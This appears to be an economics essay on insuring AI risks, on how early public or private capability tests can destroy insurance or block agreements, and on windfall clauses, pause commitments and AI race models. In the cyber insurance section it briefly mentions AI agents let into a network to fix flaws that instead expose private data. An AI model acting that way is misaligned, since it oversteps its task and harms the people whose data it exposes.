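More than 90 percent of the businesses in the Geneva Association's survey said they needed insurance against AI risks, and over two thirds would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for it. The coverage they can buy depends heavily on the type of policy and the insurer.

Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research institute RAND read insurers' filings with US state regulators for a report published in September. They found that most insurers' policies neither mention AI losses nor exclude them, so a customer might be covered but might have to go to court to find out (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). CyberCube, which models risks for insurers, made a grid of six kinds of AI event and eleven types of policy but filled in none of the squares, because coverage differs from one insurer to the next (Hinton,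 2026, *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*).

Some insurers have started to exclude AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage caused by generative AI. More than 80 percent of US property and casualty policies use ISO forms of some kind, but RAND had no figures on how many insurers had adopted the new exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who had seen a growing number of insurers apply to use them. The insurer Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for some of its specialist policies. It removes cover for almost anything connected with AI, including investor lawsuits alleging that an executive exaggerated what the company's AI could do.

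CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers are now regulating AI in the United States by withdrawing coverage. This describes general liability insurance better than cyber insurance. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most cyber insurers were clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions. QBE, for example, still covers an ordinary cyber incident even if AI helped cause it. The difficult cases have no attacker, such as when a company lets an AI agent into its own network to fix flaws and the agent exposes private data instead.

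A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI risks. Munich Re insures developers and their customers against losses from models that perform badly, invent facts or produce biased or harmful content. AXA XL covers companies that build their own AI applications against tampering with their training data. Coalition covers security failures caused by AI, including payments that employees make after a deepfake deceives them. Specialist firms such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sell separate AI policies.

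Developers also take on some of their customers' risk. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised, on certain conditions, to defend business customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright. This puts the risk on the party that knows most about how the model was made, which avoids one source of adverse selection. But it also concentrates the losses, since one court ruling against a popular model could bring claims from thousands of customers at once. Developers also struggle to find enough insurance. Econofact reports that some have considered setting aside investors' money to pay for lawsuits, and that Anthropic was reportedly using some of its own money to help pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

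Most of these policies and promises concern things that capability evaluations don't measure. Of 249 lawsuits over generative AI that RAND examined, 150 were about intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. Of 713 public incidents, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes. An insurer would have learned almost nothing about these lawsuits or incidents from a test of whether a model can break into a network. Cyber insurance is the main exception, and its sellers received a very public warning in April 2026.

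### Premiums after Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April was a warning, but cyber insurance kept getting cheaper. Cyber rates fell by 4 percent worldwide in the second quarter, according to figures from the broker Marsh in CIR Magazine's *Commercial insurance rates fall 6% in Q2*. In October, *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) reported that prices were still falling despite increasingly urgent warnings about Mythos from Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan.

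One explanation is that cyber insurers base prices on past claims, as an executive at the broker Aon told a conference in April, according to Insurance Times. The market's history supports this. Prices rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 after a wave of ransomware claims and have been falling since late 2023, according to S&P Global. In *Carriers showing more discipline even as competition continues*, which gives figures for the first quarter of 2026, the broker Lockton forecast that prices would stay flat or rise by up to 5 percent in the next quarter, but it linked this to prices nearing the lowest level that insurers would accept.

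Some insurers had also heard the warning and discounted it. Sclafane's *Mythos Myths* (2026) reports that in June Jim Williamson, the head of the insurer Everest, said the alarming case studies assumed a company with no defences. He was partly right, since UK AISI's practice networks had no active defenders, as the law firm Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) points out. But his objection doesn't apply to the flaws the model found in OpenBSD and other real software that experts had checked for years. The cyber insurer Coalition's *After Mythos* called the model a real turning point but said cyber risk was still insurable.

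Insurance claims also take time to arrive. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs most websites, fixed two critical flaws that researchers had found in audits using AI models. Attackers made millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, but two weeks later few insurance customers had filed claims, according to *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm* (Hinton, 2026). The chief underwriting officer of Coalition, a cyber insurer, thought the gap was normal and temporary. Coalition has a commercial interest in customers believing this, but a delay between a break-in and a claim is plausible.

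Insurers did change some terms during 2026. Hinton (2026), in *Criminals Run AI On Stolen Keys. Some Insurers Now Cap The Bill*, reports that QBE and others had set lower limits on losses from stolen API keys, the codes that let a company's software use an AI model and bill the company's account. They were responding to a crime that was already happening, and the report doesn't connect the change with an evaluation. Brokers expected Mythos Preview to affect insurers' questions before it affected their prices. Airmic, an association of risk managers, warned that companies unable to show that they repair flaws quickly might find it harder to renew their policies. Insurance Business' *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage* suggested that policy wording might change more than prices.

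Insurers rarely publish their pricing methods, so it is hard to establish whether any of them use capability scores directly to set prices. Aon's account of pricing and Gallagher Re's low opinion of standard benchmarks suggest that the practice is uncommon. If so, the Hirshleifer effect was weak in this market in 2026. A hospital that learned in April that attackers would soon have better tools could still buy a year's cover at a lower price than the year before. If the warning proves right, the insurers will bear the loss for that year, and the hospital will pay more when it renews.

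### Which AI risks people can share

Two hospitals whose models share a flaw can't insure each other against it. An insurer with its own capital can help, but it can run out of money if most of its customers depend on the same model.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 hospitals, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a break-in that costs $1 million. If the hospitals use different systems and the break-ins are unrelated, an insurer with $5 million can pay every claim in all but about one year in 1,900. Now suppose they all use the same model, and there is a 1 percent chance per year of an attack that works on every hospital. Average losses are still $1 million a year, but an attack costs $100 million. The insurer can pay only 5 percent of that, so even before an attack the policies give the hospitals little protection against most of their potential losses.

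Insurers are aware of this. Gallagher Re warned that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across many industries and countries at once, according to Bolivar in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. RAND adds that a court ruling could do the same if it made a practice that many companies had adopted unlawful. In the Reuters report that Claims Journal carried, an executive at Verisk, ISO's parent company, said such events were one focus of the exclusions that parts of the industry were discussing.

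The table sorts some of the main risks by who could share them. Its last column is an inference from the earlier examples.

| Risk | Who could share it | What an early public test does to the insurance |
|---|---|---|
| One AI product takes customers from another | The two companies, or investors who own both | Destroys any contract they would have signed |
| AI lowers pay in one occupation and raises it in another | Workers in both, mostly through taxes and benefits | Destroys little, because hardly anyone sells private cover |
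| One hospital's model has a flaw that others lack | Hospitals in general, through an insurer | Makes cover dearer for that hospital and cheaper for the rest |
| Every hospital's model has the same flaw | Insurers and their investors, up to the capital they hold | Destroys whatever cover that capital could have supported |
| A catastrophe harms every country | Almost nobody | Destroys almost nothing |

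The Hirshleifer effect therefore tends to be smaller when the potential harm is more severe. The tests that matter most for safety check for dangers that could hurt everyone, such as help with biological weapons. These tests have the least insurance to destroy, and acting early on their results brings the most benefit. A test that shows which of two office assistants is better does little for safety, but it might ruin a useful contract between their makers.

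### Tests that make cover possible

All of this assumes that insurers would sell cover if nobody ran the test, but they often won't because they don't know what to charge. CSIS, citing a 2025 Geneva Association report, says that generative AI fails three of the nine criteria insurers use to judge whether a risk is insurable, and nearly fails five more. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the risk from AI agents as largely unpriced.

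Suppose a break-in would cost a hospital $10 million. The chance of one this year is either 1 or 5 percent, depending on how easily attackers can manipulate the hospital's AI model, and nobody knows which. The hospital considers the two equally likely, so its expected loss is $300,000. Because it is cautious, it would pay up to $400,000 for insurance. But the insurer fears that hospitals with easily manipulated models will be the most eager to buy, so it assumes a 5 percent chance and charges $500,000, and the hospital goes uninsured.

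If a public test then shows the true risk, the two sides can agree on a premium. The insurer charges $100,000 if the risk is 1 percent and $500,000 if it is 5 percent. The hospital will now pay the higher premium because its expected loss is just as large. The test creates a new risk for the hospital, that its premium will be $400,000 higher, but removes the far worse risk of an uninsured $10 million loss.

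This result depends on how the insurer handles uncertainty. If it had been willing to average the two possibilities and charge $300,000, the hospital would have bought the policy without the test, and the test would only have made the hospital's premium unpredictable. Early public tests therefore help when uncertain insurers would otherwise refuse cover or charge for the worst case, but do harm when insurers already spread the risk across their customers. Separate AI policies seem closer to the first case, and ordinary cyber insurance to the second.

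Munich Re's AI insurance team offers some support for this. One of its leaders says in Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here — and Insurers Are Learning to Write the Rules* that the team includes research scientists who look for reliable ways to measure the risks of models whose inner workings they can't inspect. He adds that asking customers more questions isn't enough, and that the team developed its own pricing method. A test of how often a model makes mistakes in a particular job is more useful for setting prices than a general benchmark score, because it measures what the policy covers.

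### Trading on results before others see them

Customers who buy insurance because of a private test result are trading on knowledge that the price doesn't reflect. Hirshleifer calculated the value of such knowledge in a model economy where a person starts with 100 units of corn today and will have 200 next year if the year is good or 80 if it is bad.

Suppose one person secretly learns that next year will be good. Their 80 claims to bad-year corn are now worthless, but the neighbours don't know this and still pay 0.5 for each. The person sells them for 40 units of today's corn and uses that to buy 133.3 more claims to good-year corn at 0.3 each, ending up with 333.3 next year instead of 200. If they learn that the year will be bad, they do the reverse and end up with 200 instead of 80. Calculated before they learn which year is coming, their expected utility rises from 9.5370 to 10.2100,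 which is as good as having 40 percent more corn both this year and next.

The person gains much more by speculating. After secret news of a good year, they can put their entire wealth of 200 into good-year claims at 0.3 and then tell everyone the news. The price rises to 0.5, which makes the claims worth 333.3. The speculator can then consume 166.7 units today and 333.3 next year. After secret news of a bad year, the same strategy gives 250 today and 200 next year. Expected utility rises to 10.8830, equivalent to 96 percent more corn in both years. Public news was worth at most about 0.4 percent more corn to the same people.

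All of this profit comes from the neighbours, who sold their claims too cheaply. The speculator has a reason to keep quiet while trading and to publicise the news afterwards.

Hirshleifer's real-world example was Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years in mostly fruitless lawsuits against people who copied it. Whitney was also the first to know that cotton was about to become much cheaper to process, and could have speculated on cotton, the land that grew it or the businesses that shipped it. The people who test an unreleased AI model, including the developer's staff, outside evaluators and some government officials, are in a similar position. They may know weeks before anybody else that a model can do the work of a software company's main product. Insider trading laws forbid some of the trades they could make, but the affected companies may be ones they have never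 worked for.

News about AI models can move share prices. On 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value, or nearly $600 billion, as investors reacted to R1, a strong and apparently cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier, so anyone who had read its paper and tried the model could have traded before the fall using only public information. Such trades are also uncertain. Nvidia's shares later recovered and reached new highs, because cheaper AI did not reduce demand for chips as many investors had feared.

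Hirshleifer thought that this kind of uncertainty would limit speculation, since Whitney could not be sure that the gin would make cotton cheaper when so much else affected its price. Similarly, a tester who learns that a model is very good at hacking can't be sure whether shares in security companies will fall because the model can do their work, or rise because frightened customers buy more protection. An employee's savings also limit how much they can bet, and it's hard to sell the secret to somebody richer without first proving it's true.

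A private test result can destroy the same insurance that a public one would. Suppose B has secretly seen a perfect test of the AI model before it and A sign their contract. B will sign only if the result is "strong", because A then has to pay. If A knows that B has seen the result, it can infer from B's willingness to sign that B expects to be paid, so A will refuse. The long-term care insurance market survived a few well-informed customers because most people knew nothing special about their own risk, but a contract between two companies has no other customers to share the loss.

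## Agreements made before anyone knows who will gain

No insurer sells cover against a rival company or country building the most capable AI first. To share a risk that large, people have to rely on treaties, laws and public pledges. Often no court can enforce these agreements, and they usually need the consent of whoever ends up paying. A test that shows who will pay can therefore prevent an agreement, just as it would stop companies A and B from signing their contract. But the parties can write an agreement that takes effect only if a test gives a particular result.

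### The veil of uncertainty

Players who choose the rules of a card game before the deal have no reason to favour strong hands, because they don't know who will get them. In 1962 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock used a similar comparison to explain how selfish people could agree on a constitution. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*, they assume that each person expects to win some future votes and lose others, but can't predict which. Each person therefore prefers rules that work well for an average member of the group.

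Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, credit Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan with the name for this idea, the veil of uncertainty. It resembles the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Unlike Rawls's veil, which is a thought experiment, the veil of uncertainty consists of things people really don't know yet, which a test can reveal.

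Buchanan and Tullock say their argument fails when a group already has an advantage and expects to keep it, because that group has no selfish reason to accept rules that treat everyone equally. They thought some movement between groups would be enough to avoid this problem. By the same reasoning, an AI developer six months ahead of its rivals might accept equal terms if the lead often changes hands, but not if a test convinced it that its lead was permanent.

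Uncertainty about who will gain can also block a good agreement if only some people face it. *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2009) cites a result of this kind by the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik. For example, suppose 45 of 100 voters know that a reform would give them 10 each. Among the other 55 voters, 15 would also gain 10 and 40 would lose 5, but none of them knows which group they are in. These 55 voters each expect to lose about 0.9, so they vote the reform down, even though it would have benefited 60 voters and raised total income by 400. If a test had identified the winners before the vote, the reform would have passed.

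### A climate pact for three countries

Economists have studied the argument in models of climate treaties. No court can force a country to join such a treaty, and countries that stay out still benefit from the members' efforts. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, argued that similar countries form coalitions more easily, and that countries are more alike before they learn how climate change will affect each of them. They concluded that earlier talks are more likely to succeed, and that better scientific information may do more harm than good.

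In an example from Finus and Pintassilgo's version of this three-country model, cutting pollution by q units costs a country q²/2. Each unit cut anywhere is worth 1 to one country, 2 to another and 3 to the third. Members of a pact choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while each outsider considers only itself.

If no country knows which one it is, each expects a benefit of 2 per unit cut. In a pact of all three, every country cuts 6 units and expects a net benefit of 18. A country that left would save most of its own costs, but the other two would then cut less, so it would still expect 18. No country gains by leaving, so the pact barely holds.

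Now suppose scientists work out which country is which before the talks begin. The table shows what each country would get.

| Benefit per unit cut | In a pact of all three | If it alone leaves | If there is no pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 | 13.5 |

The country with the least to gain would pay for large cuts that mainly help the others, so it leaves. A pact between any two countries also fails, because one of them would do better with no pact. Total cuts fall from 18 units to 6, and the countries get 29 between them instead of 54.

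These countries lose what they would have gained by working together. Unlike A and B, they aren't losing insurance, because they don't mind risk. *Learning and international environmental agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008) cites Hirshleifer's paper as an early example of information with negative value.

If the three countries join first and learn afterwards, the pact survives and they still get 54 in total, but only because members in the model can't leave once they have joined. Payments between countries can also save the pact, even when everyone knows who gains. If the country that benefits most pays 11.5 to the one that benefits least and 1 to the one in the middle, the three end up with 23.5, 11.5 and 19, and each has more than it would get by leaving.

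Finus and Pintassilgo still find that early knowledge does harm when there are four or more countries and no such payments. Three countries join the pact if they know nothing about their individual benefits, but only two join if they know everything. With well-designed payments and at least ten countries, however, it is best to learn first. A pact between very different countries saves a lot by dividing the work efficiently, and the payments keep enough countries in the pact to achieve those savings.

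Other economists have reached different conclusions about how much timing matters. Kolstad, in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, measures the difficulty of an agreement by the side payments needed to make everyone willing to join, and finds that uncertainty makes agreement easier. Fujita, in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, extends Na and Shin's model to any number of countries and finds no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning.

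### News that affects everyone alike

In the three-country example, the countries knew the total benefit of cutting pollution but not how it would be divided. Finus and Pintassilgo also study the opposite case, in which all countries will benefit equally but nobody knows how much. Learning first then doesn't harm the pact, and it helps the members choose the right cuts. The result also changes if the uncertainty is about the cost of each country's cuts. In that case, learning is always better than not learning when there are payments between countries.

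Kolstad and Ulph are more pessimistic about news that affects everyone alike. In their model, a country either pollutes or doesn't. Suppose there are 20 countries and each earns 100 by polluting. Each polluter does damage of either 10 or 55, with even odds, to every country, including itself. Members of a pact will stop polluting only if each member's pollution would do them at least 100 of damage in total. That takes ten members if the damage is low and two if it is high. A larger pact doesn't last, because any member could leave without causing the others to start polluting again. The pact is therefore smaller when pollution does more harm.

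If the countries never learn the damage, they act on its average value of 32.5. Four of them join, and the average net loss from pollution is 8,800. If they learn the damage before deciding whether to join, an average of six join, but the average loss rises to 9,500. If they join first and learn the damage later, only two join, and the average loss rises to 10,000. If the damage turns out to be low, it isn't worthwhile for those two to stop polluting.

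Finus and Pintassilgo trace the disagreement to the all-or-nothing choice. In reality, countries can choose how much to cut and adjust that amount in response to the news. The pessimistic result is therefore less convincing as a general rule, but it is more relevant to AI agreements that offer only two options, such as pausing a training run or continuing it.

### Sharing a windfall

In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make the best-known proposal for agreeing in advance to share the profits of AI. They suggest that AI companies promise now to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits they make later, meaning profits that a company could earn only through a breakthrough that transforms the economy. The money would go to people in general, with particular attention to those whom the technology harmed. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the clause as a starting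 point for debate, not a complete solution.

*Democratising AI* (2023) lists the clause as one of several ways to spread AI's profits. Spreading them could help people who lose their jobs to automation and keep the gap between countries from widening. Taxes could do the same, but they might not be enough if a few companies made monopoly profits.

A promise of this kind is cheap when success is unlikely. Suppose a company thinks it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making $1 trillion from a breakthrough. Promising half of that would cost it $500 million on average. If a test showed that it had made the breakthrough, the same promise would cost $500 billion.

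Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found that the clause could also make AI development safer. They added it to an existing model of a race in which taking more care slows a company down. In their standard case, two companies compete, and the loser gets half as much as the winner if there is no disaster. Their formulas give a 23 percent chance of disaster. On a scale where winning safely and keeping the whole prize is worth 100, each company's expected payoff is about 58 before it knows how capable it is.

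Suppose both companies promise to donate the entire prize, and each values a donated prize 80 percent as much as one it keeps. The donation is worth 80 to each company whoever wins, so neither has a reason to cut corners. The risk of disaster falls to zero and both companies are better off. They would still sign if they valued donated money only about 60 percent as much as their own.

The clause would bind only once every competitor had signed, so no company would have to go first. But Buchanan and Tullock warned that when everyone must consent, each party can hold out for better terms. A developer that cared less about safety than the others could hold out for a smaller pledge.

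Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would rarely want to back out after learning how capable their rivals are, but a calculation with their formulas suggests that this doesn't hold for a company that is well ahead. In the table, a lead of 1 equals the speed a company gives up to be completely safe. The second column is also the percentage chance of avoiding disaster without a clause.

| Size of the lead | Leader's expected value with no clause | Leader's value with a full pledge | Share the leader would now choose to pledge |
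|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 80 | 83% |
| 0.3 | 60 | 80 | 45% |
| 0.45 | 90 | 80 | 12% |
| 0.5 or more | 100 | 80 | 0% |

In a close race, the leader keeps its promise because it needs the other company to stay calm. Once its lead exceeds 0.4, which happens 64 percent of the time in the standard case, it would rather have no clause than the full pledge it signed. Most of these leaders are so far ahead that they would be completely safe anyway, so if they withdrew, others would lose their share of the prize but wouldn't be in more danger. A leader with a slightly smaller lead would accept a smaller pledge, still large enough to prevent disaster. In this model, a public test of who is ahead does much more damage to profit-sharing than to safety.

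A company can change such a promise as success becomes more likely, as OpenAI did. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The cap resembled a windfall clause because it had no effect unless profits were enormous. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth around $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

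The nonprofit now benefits from moderate success, which the cap didn't guarantee, but it has given up most of its claim on extreme profits. OpenAI needed to raise money, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the cap had made sense when it looked as if one developer might dominate. No test result caused the change, but by then investors had much more reason than in 2019 to expect large profits, and therefore to want the cap removed.

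### Promises that a test sets off

The if-then commitments that Open Philanthropy describes work like contingent contracts, because the test result puts the agreement into effect instead of preventing it.

Suppose two developers have each built a new model. One of the models could help people make biological weapons, but neither developer knows which. The developer of the dangerous model would lose 40 by holding it back. If it released the model, each developer would lose 30 through the damage and the public reaction. If a test identifies the dangerous model before the two have agreed on anything, its developer will release it because that is the smaller loss.

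Before the test, both developers would sign a pact under which whichever one has the dangerous model holds it back. Each would then have an even chance of losing 40, an average loss of 20, instead of a certain loss of 30. After the test, the developer with the dangerous model could save 10 by breaking the pact. But both would comply if each had paid a deposit of more than 10 that it would lose by breaking it.

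Even without a pact, the lucky developer could offer the other between 10 and 30 to hold its model back, and both would gain. The climate models use the same remedy, with payments between countries. But competition authorities might object to one AI company paying another to stay off the market.

Once the developers have signed, a more accurate test is better for both of them, although the same accuracy ruins an agreement if the result comes too early. If the test picks out the wrong model, the dangerous one reaches the public. With a test of accuracy q, the average cost to each developer is 20 + 30(1 − q), which is 29 if the test is 70 percent accurate, 23 if it is 90 percent accurate and 20 if it is perfect. Below about 67 percent, they would do better without the pact.

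### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic made the best-known commitment of this kind in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. It promised to pause the training of more powerful models if their capabilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. In May 2025 the company applied a less drastic part of the policy. It couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it introduced stricter security and filters for that model. Anthropic kept its commitment even though the evidence was inconclusive, but it gave up fairly little by doing so, since it could still release the model the same day.

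In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful competitors carried on. The example of the two developers partly supports this argument. A developer that holds its model back loses 40, and it loses another 30 if a rival soon releases an equally dangerous model. A promise by one developer does not prevent the second loss, as a pact between the two would have.

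The argument also shows how weak the original commitment was, since nobody had promised Anthropic anything in return and no other party could hold the company to it. The main penalty for dropping the promise was damage to Anthropic's reputation. In November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

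Later that month Anthropic slowed down anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. So a developer may pause without having promised to, perhaps for longer than a narrow rule would have required. But a voluntary delay does less to coordinate an industry, because rivals can't promise to match it without knowing in advance what would cause it or how long it would last.

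### Thresholds in law

A law can solve part of this problem by applying the same rule to every developer, including those that would not have volunteered. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. This trigger doesn't depend on a capability test, and a developer can work out before training whether it will apply. But it is crude, because two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ greatly in what they can do.

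California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer to an if-then commitment. It requires the largest developers to publish how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what they do to reduce the risk. They must follow the policy they publish, but they write it themselves and can change it if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law therefore requires a developer to follow its current policy but doesn't stop it from adopting a weaker one. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

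Penalties matter as much as thresholds. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that takes in more than $1 billion a week, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $2 billion for a company of that size. In the example of the two developers, the pact would hold only if the penalty for breaking it were larger than the 10 saved by doing so.

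### Waiting for proof of danger

One objection to agreeing this early is that governments and companies rarely accept burdensome commitments until they have evidence of danger. Kolstad and Ulph cite the economist Richard Cooper, who suggested that countries cooperate on a shared problem only after they have resolved most of the uncertainty. President George W. Bush cited incomplete scientific knowledge as one reason for opposing the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2001. Governments can use uncertainty as an excuse, but the political scientist Keisuke Iida, whom Finus and Pintassilgo cite, found that they also tend to underestimate what they would gain by cooperating under uncertainty.

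Risk aversion strengthens the case for waiting. Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus (2018), in *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements*, added risk aversion to Kolstad and Ulph's model and ran 500,000 simulations. When countries were indifferent to risk, never learning the damage gave the best result in about 87 percent of cases, and learning it before deciding whether to join was best in about 11 percent. When countries were extremely risk-averse, never learning was best in about 2 percent of cases and learning before deciding in about 92 percent. With risk aversion at about 1, the level assumed for the owners of A and B, learning first was already best more often than never learning.

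This is the reverse of the insurance examples, where people's dislike of risk made early news harmful. The difference is that the climate damage in this model is an aggregate risk, so countries have nobody to share it with. If cautious countries don't know how severe the damage will be, they plan for the worst case, in which even a small pact is worthwhile. In the example with 20 countries, the pact would shrink from four members towards two. With two members, the average loss would be 9,900, compared with 9,500 if the countries learned the damage first. Ulph and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why it took so long to get from the Kyoto Protocol to the more substantial Paris Agreement.

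The objection is therefore right about evidence that everyone is in danger, but it doesn't apply to evidence about who will gain or lose. Suppose the two developers think there is a 10 percent chance that either model is dangerous, and negotiating a pact would cost each of them 2. The pact saves each developer 10 if one of the models is dangerous, so on average it saves each of them 1, which is less than the cost of negotiating, and they don't negotiate. If a test then shows that one of the models is dangerous without revealing which, the pact is worth 10 to each developer and they sign it, but if the test also shows which model is dangerous, that model's developer refuses.

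Real evaluations rarely separate the two kinds of news, because evaluators nearly always test a particular company's model and name it. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, for example, alerted governments to the danger of AI hacking, but it also gave Anthropic's rivals good reason to think they were behind.

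## What rival developers do when they learn the results

Test results can also do harm by changing how hard developers race. This differs from the harm in Hirshleifer's corn economy, where an announcement can hurt people even if every harvest stays the same, because they lose the chance to insure one another.

Signing contracts before test results come out protects people from the Hirshleifer effect, but it does little to stop a rival outside the contract from rushing its next model once it sees the results. An agreement to share the gains, such as the windfall clause, helps with both problems because it leaves rivals with less to insure and less reason to race.

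### Two teams racing to finish first

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the race model that Bova and colleagues later extended. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, there is a disaster and everybody gets nothing. Losing teams still get part of the value of winning if the winner's AI works, and Armstrong and colleagues call the part they miss "enmity".

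Suppose both teams know that one of them leads by 0.2, and that losing to a safe winner is worth half as much as winning. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a level below 0.2, which would make winning worth less than 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2, so the other team doesn't challenge. It would challenge if the leader chose a higher safety level, so the leader accepts a 60 percent chance of disaster to stay in front. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader could be completely safe and still stay in front.

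The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams under three conditions: nobody knows either team's capability, each team knows only its own, or each knows both. A maximum capability of 2 means that the strongest possible team would beat the weakest even if only the strongest took full precautions.

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Risk of disaster if nobody knows | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if both know both |
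|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1.44 | 90% | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 90% | 0% | 13% | 27% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous varies. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the big risks, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the other team is close behind. As the maximum rises, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close together. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge when capability matters a lot, but can be safer when it matters little.

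### Adding luck

The highest score always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology, and a lead in performance (capability minus safety) only makes a state more likely to win. How much more likely depends on the race's decisiveness, m. A state with a lead of k wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−mk)), so a lead of 0.1 gives it a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 99 percent if m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because reducing safety does more to help a state win.

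In the main example, the maximum capability is 1.44 and enmity is 90 percent. If neither state knows its own capability, each has an even chance of winning when both are equally careful. Cutting corners then makes a state slightly more likely to win, but it makes the prize less safe in the half of cases where the state would have won anyway. Both states choose a safety of 80 percent even if the better performer always wins, and about 95 percent if m is 6.

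A state that learns it is weak has less to lose and would rarely win by being careful, so it takes more risks. This puts pressure on strong states too, because weak rivals that cut corners perform almost as well as strong ones that don't. When the better performer always wins, each state's safety equals its capability divided by 1.9. Even the strongest possible state chooses a safety level of only 76 percent, which is less than it would choose if it didn't know its capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that, however decisive the race is, states are at least as safe when none knows its own capability as when each privately knows its own.

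A developer that tests its model in secret moves from ignorance towards private knowledge, so this result is an argument against testing, not against publishing. The argument is weak because the race model leaves out the main purpose of a safety test, which is to find faults the developer can fix. In practice, developers also have some idea of their strength before they run any test.

Publishing makes private knowledge public, which leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart in capability, but to cut corners on safety if they discover they are close. Suppose m is 6 and enmity is 90 percent. If the states know they are equally capable, both choose a safety of 37 percent, and the risk of disaster is 63 percent. If they know that one is ahead by 1, the leader takes full precautions. The other state chooses a safety of about 30 percent but has only a 15 percent chance of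 winning, so the overall risk is about 10 percent.

Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is, measured by m. When m falls from 20 to 5, equally matched states that know they are level raise their safety from 11 to 44 percent, because a small lead no longer settles the race. A state with a capability of 0.5 that knows only its own capability raises its safety much less, from 27 to 39 percent. It doesn't expect its rival to be exactly level, so the change in m has less effect on what it gains from a little extra speed. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' figure for the main example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in less decisive races, where m is below 6, and more dangerous in more decisive ones.

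How much publicity raises the risk also depends on how widely capabilities vary. If the better performer always wins, the risk in the main example is almost exactly the same whether knowledge is private or public (second row of the table). But with a maximum capability of 3, publicity doubles the risk.

It is hard to say how decisive the race between AI developers is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low when scientists are still looking for something that works. Most frontier models improve on earlier ones, which suggests that the race is decisive. But the lead often changes hands and several companies earn large revenues at once, so a small lead in one round matters much less than it would in a race with a single prize.

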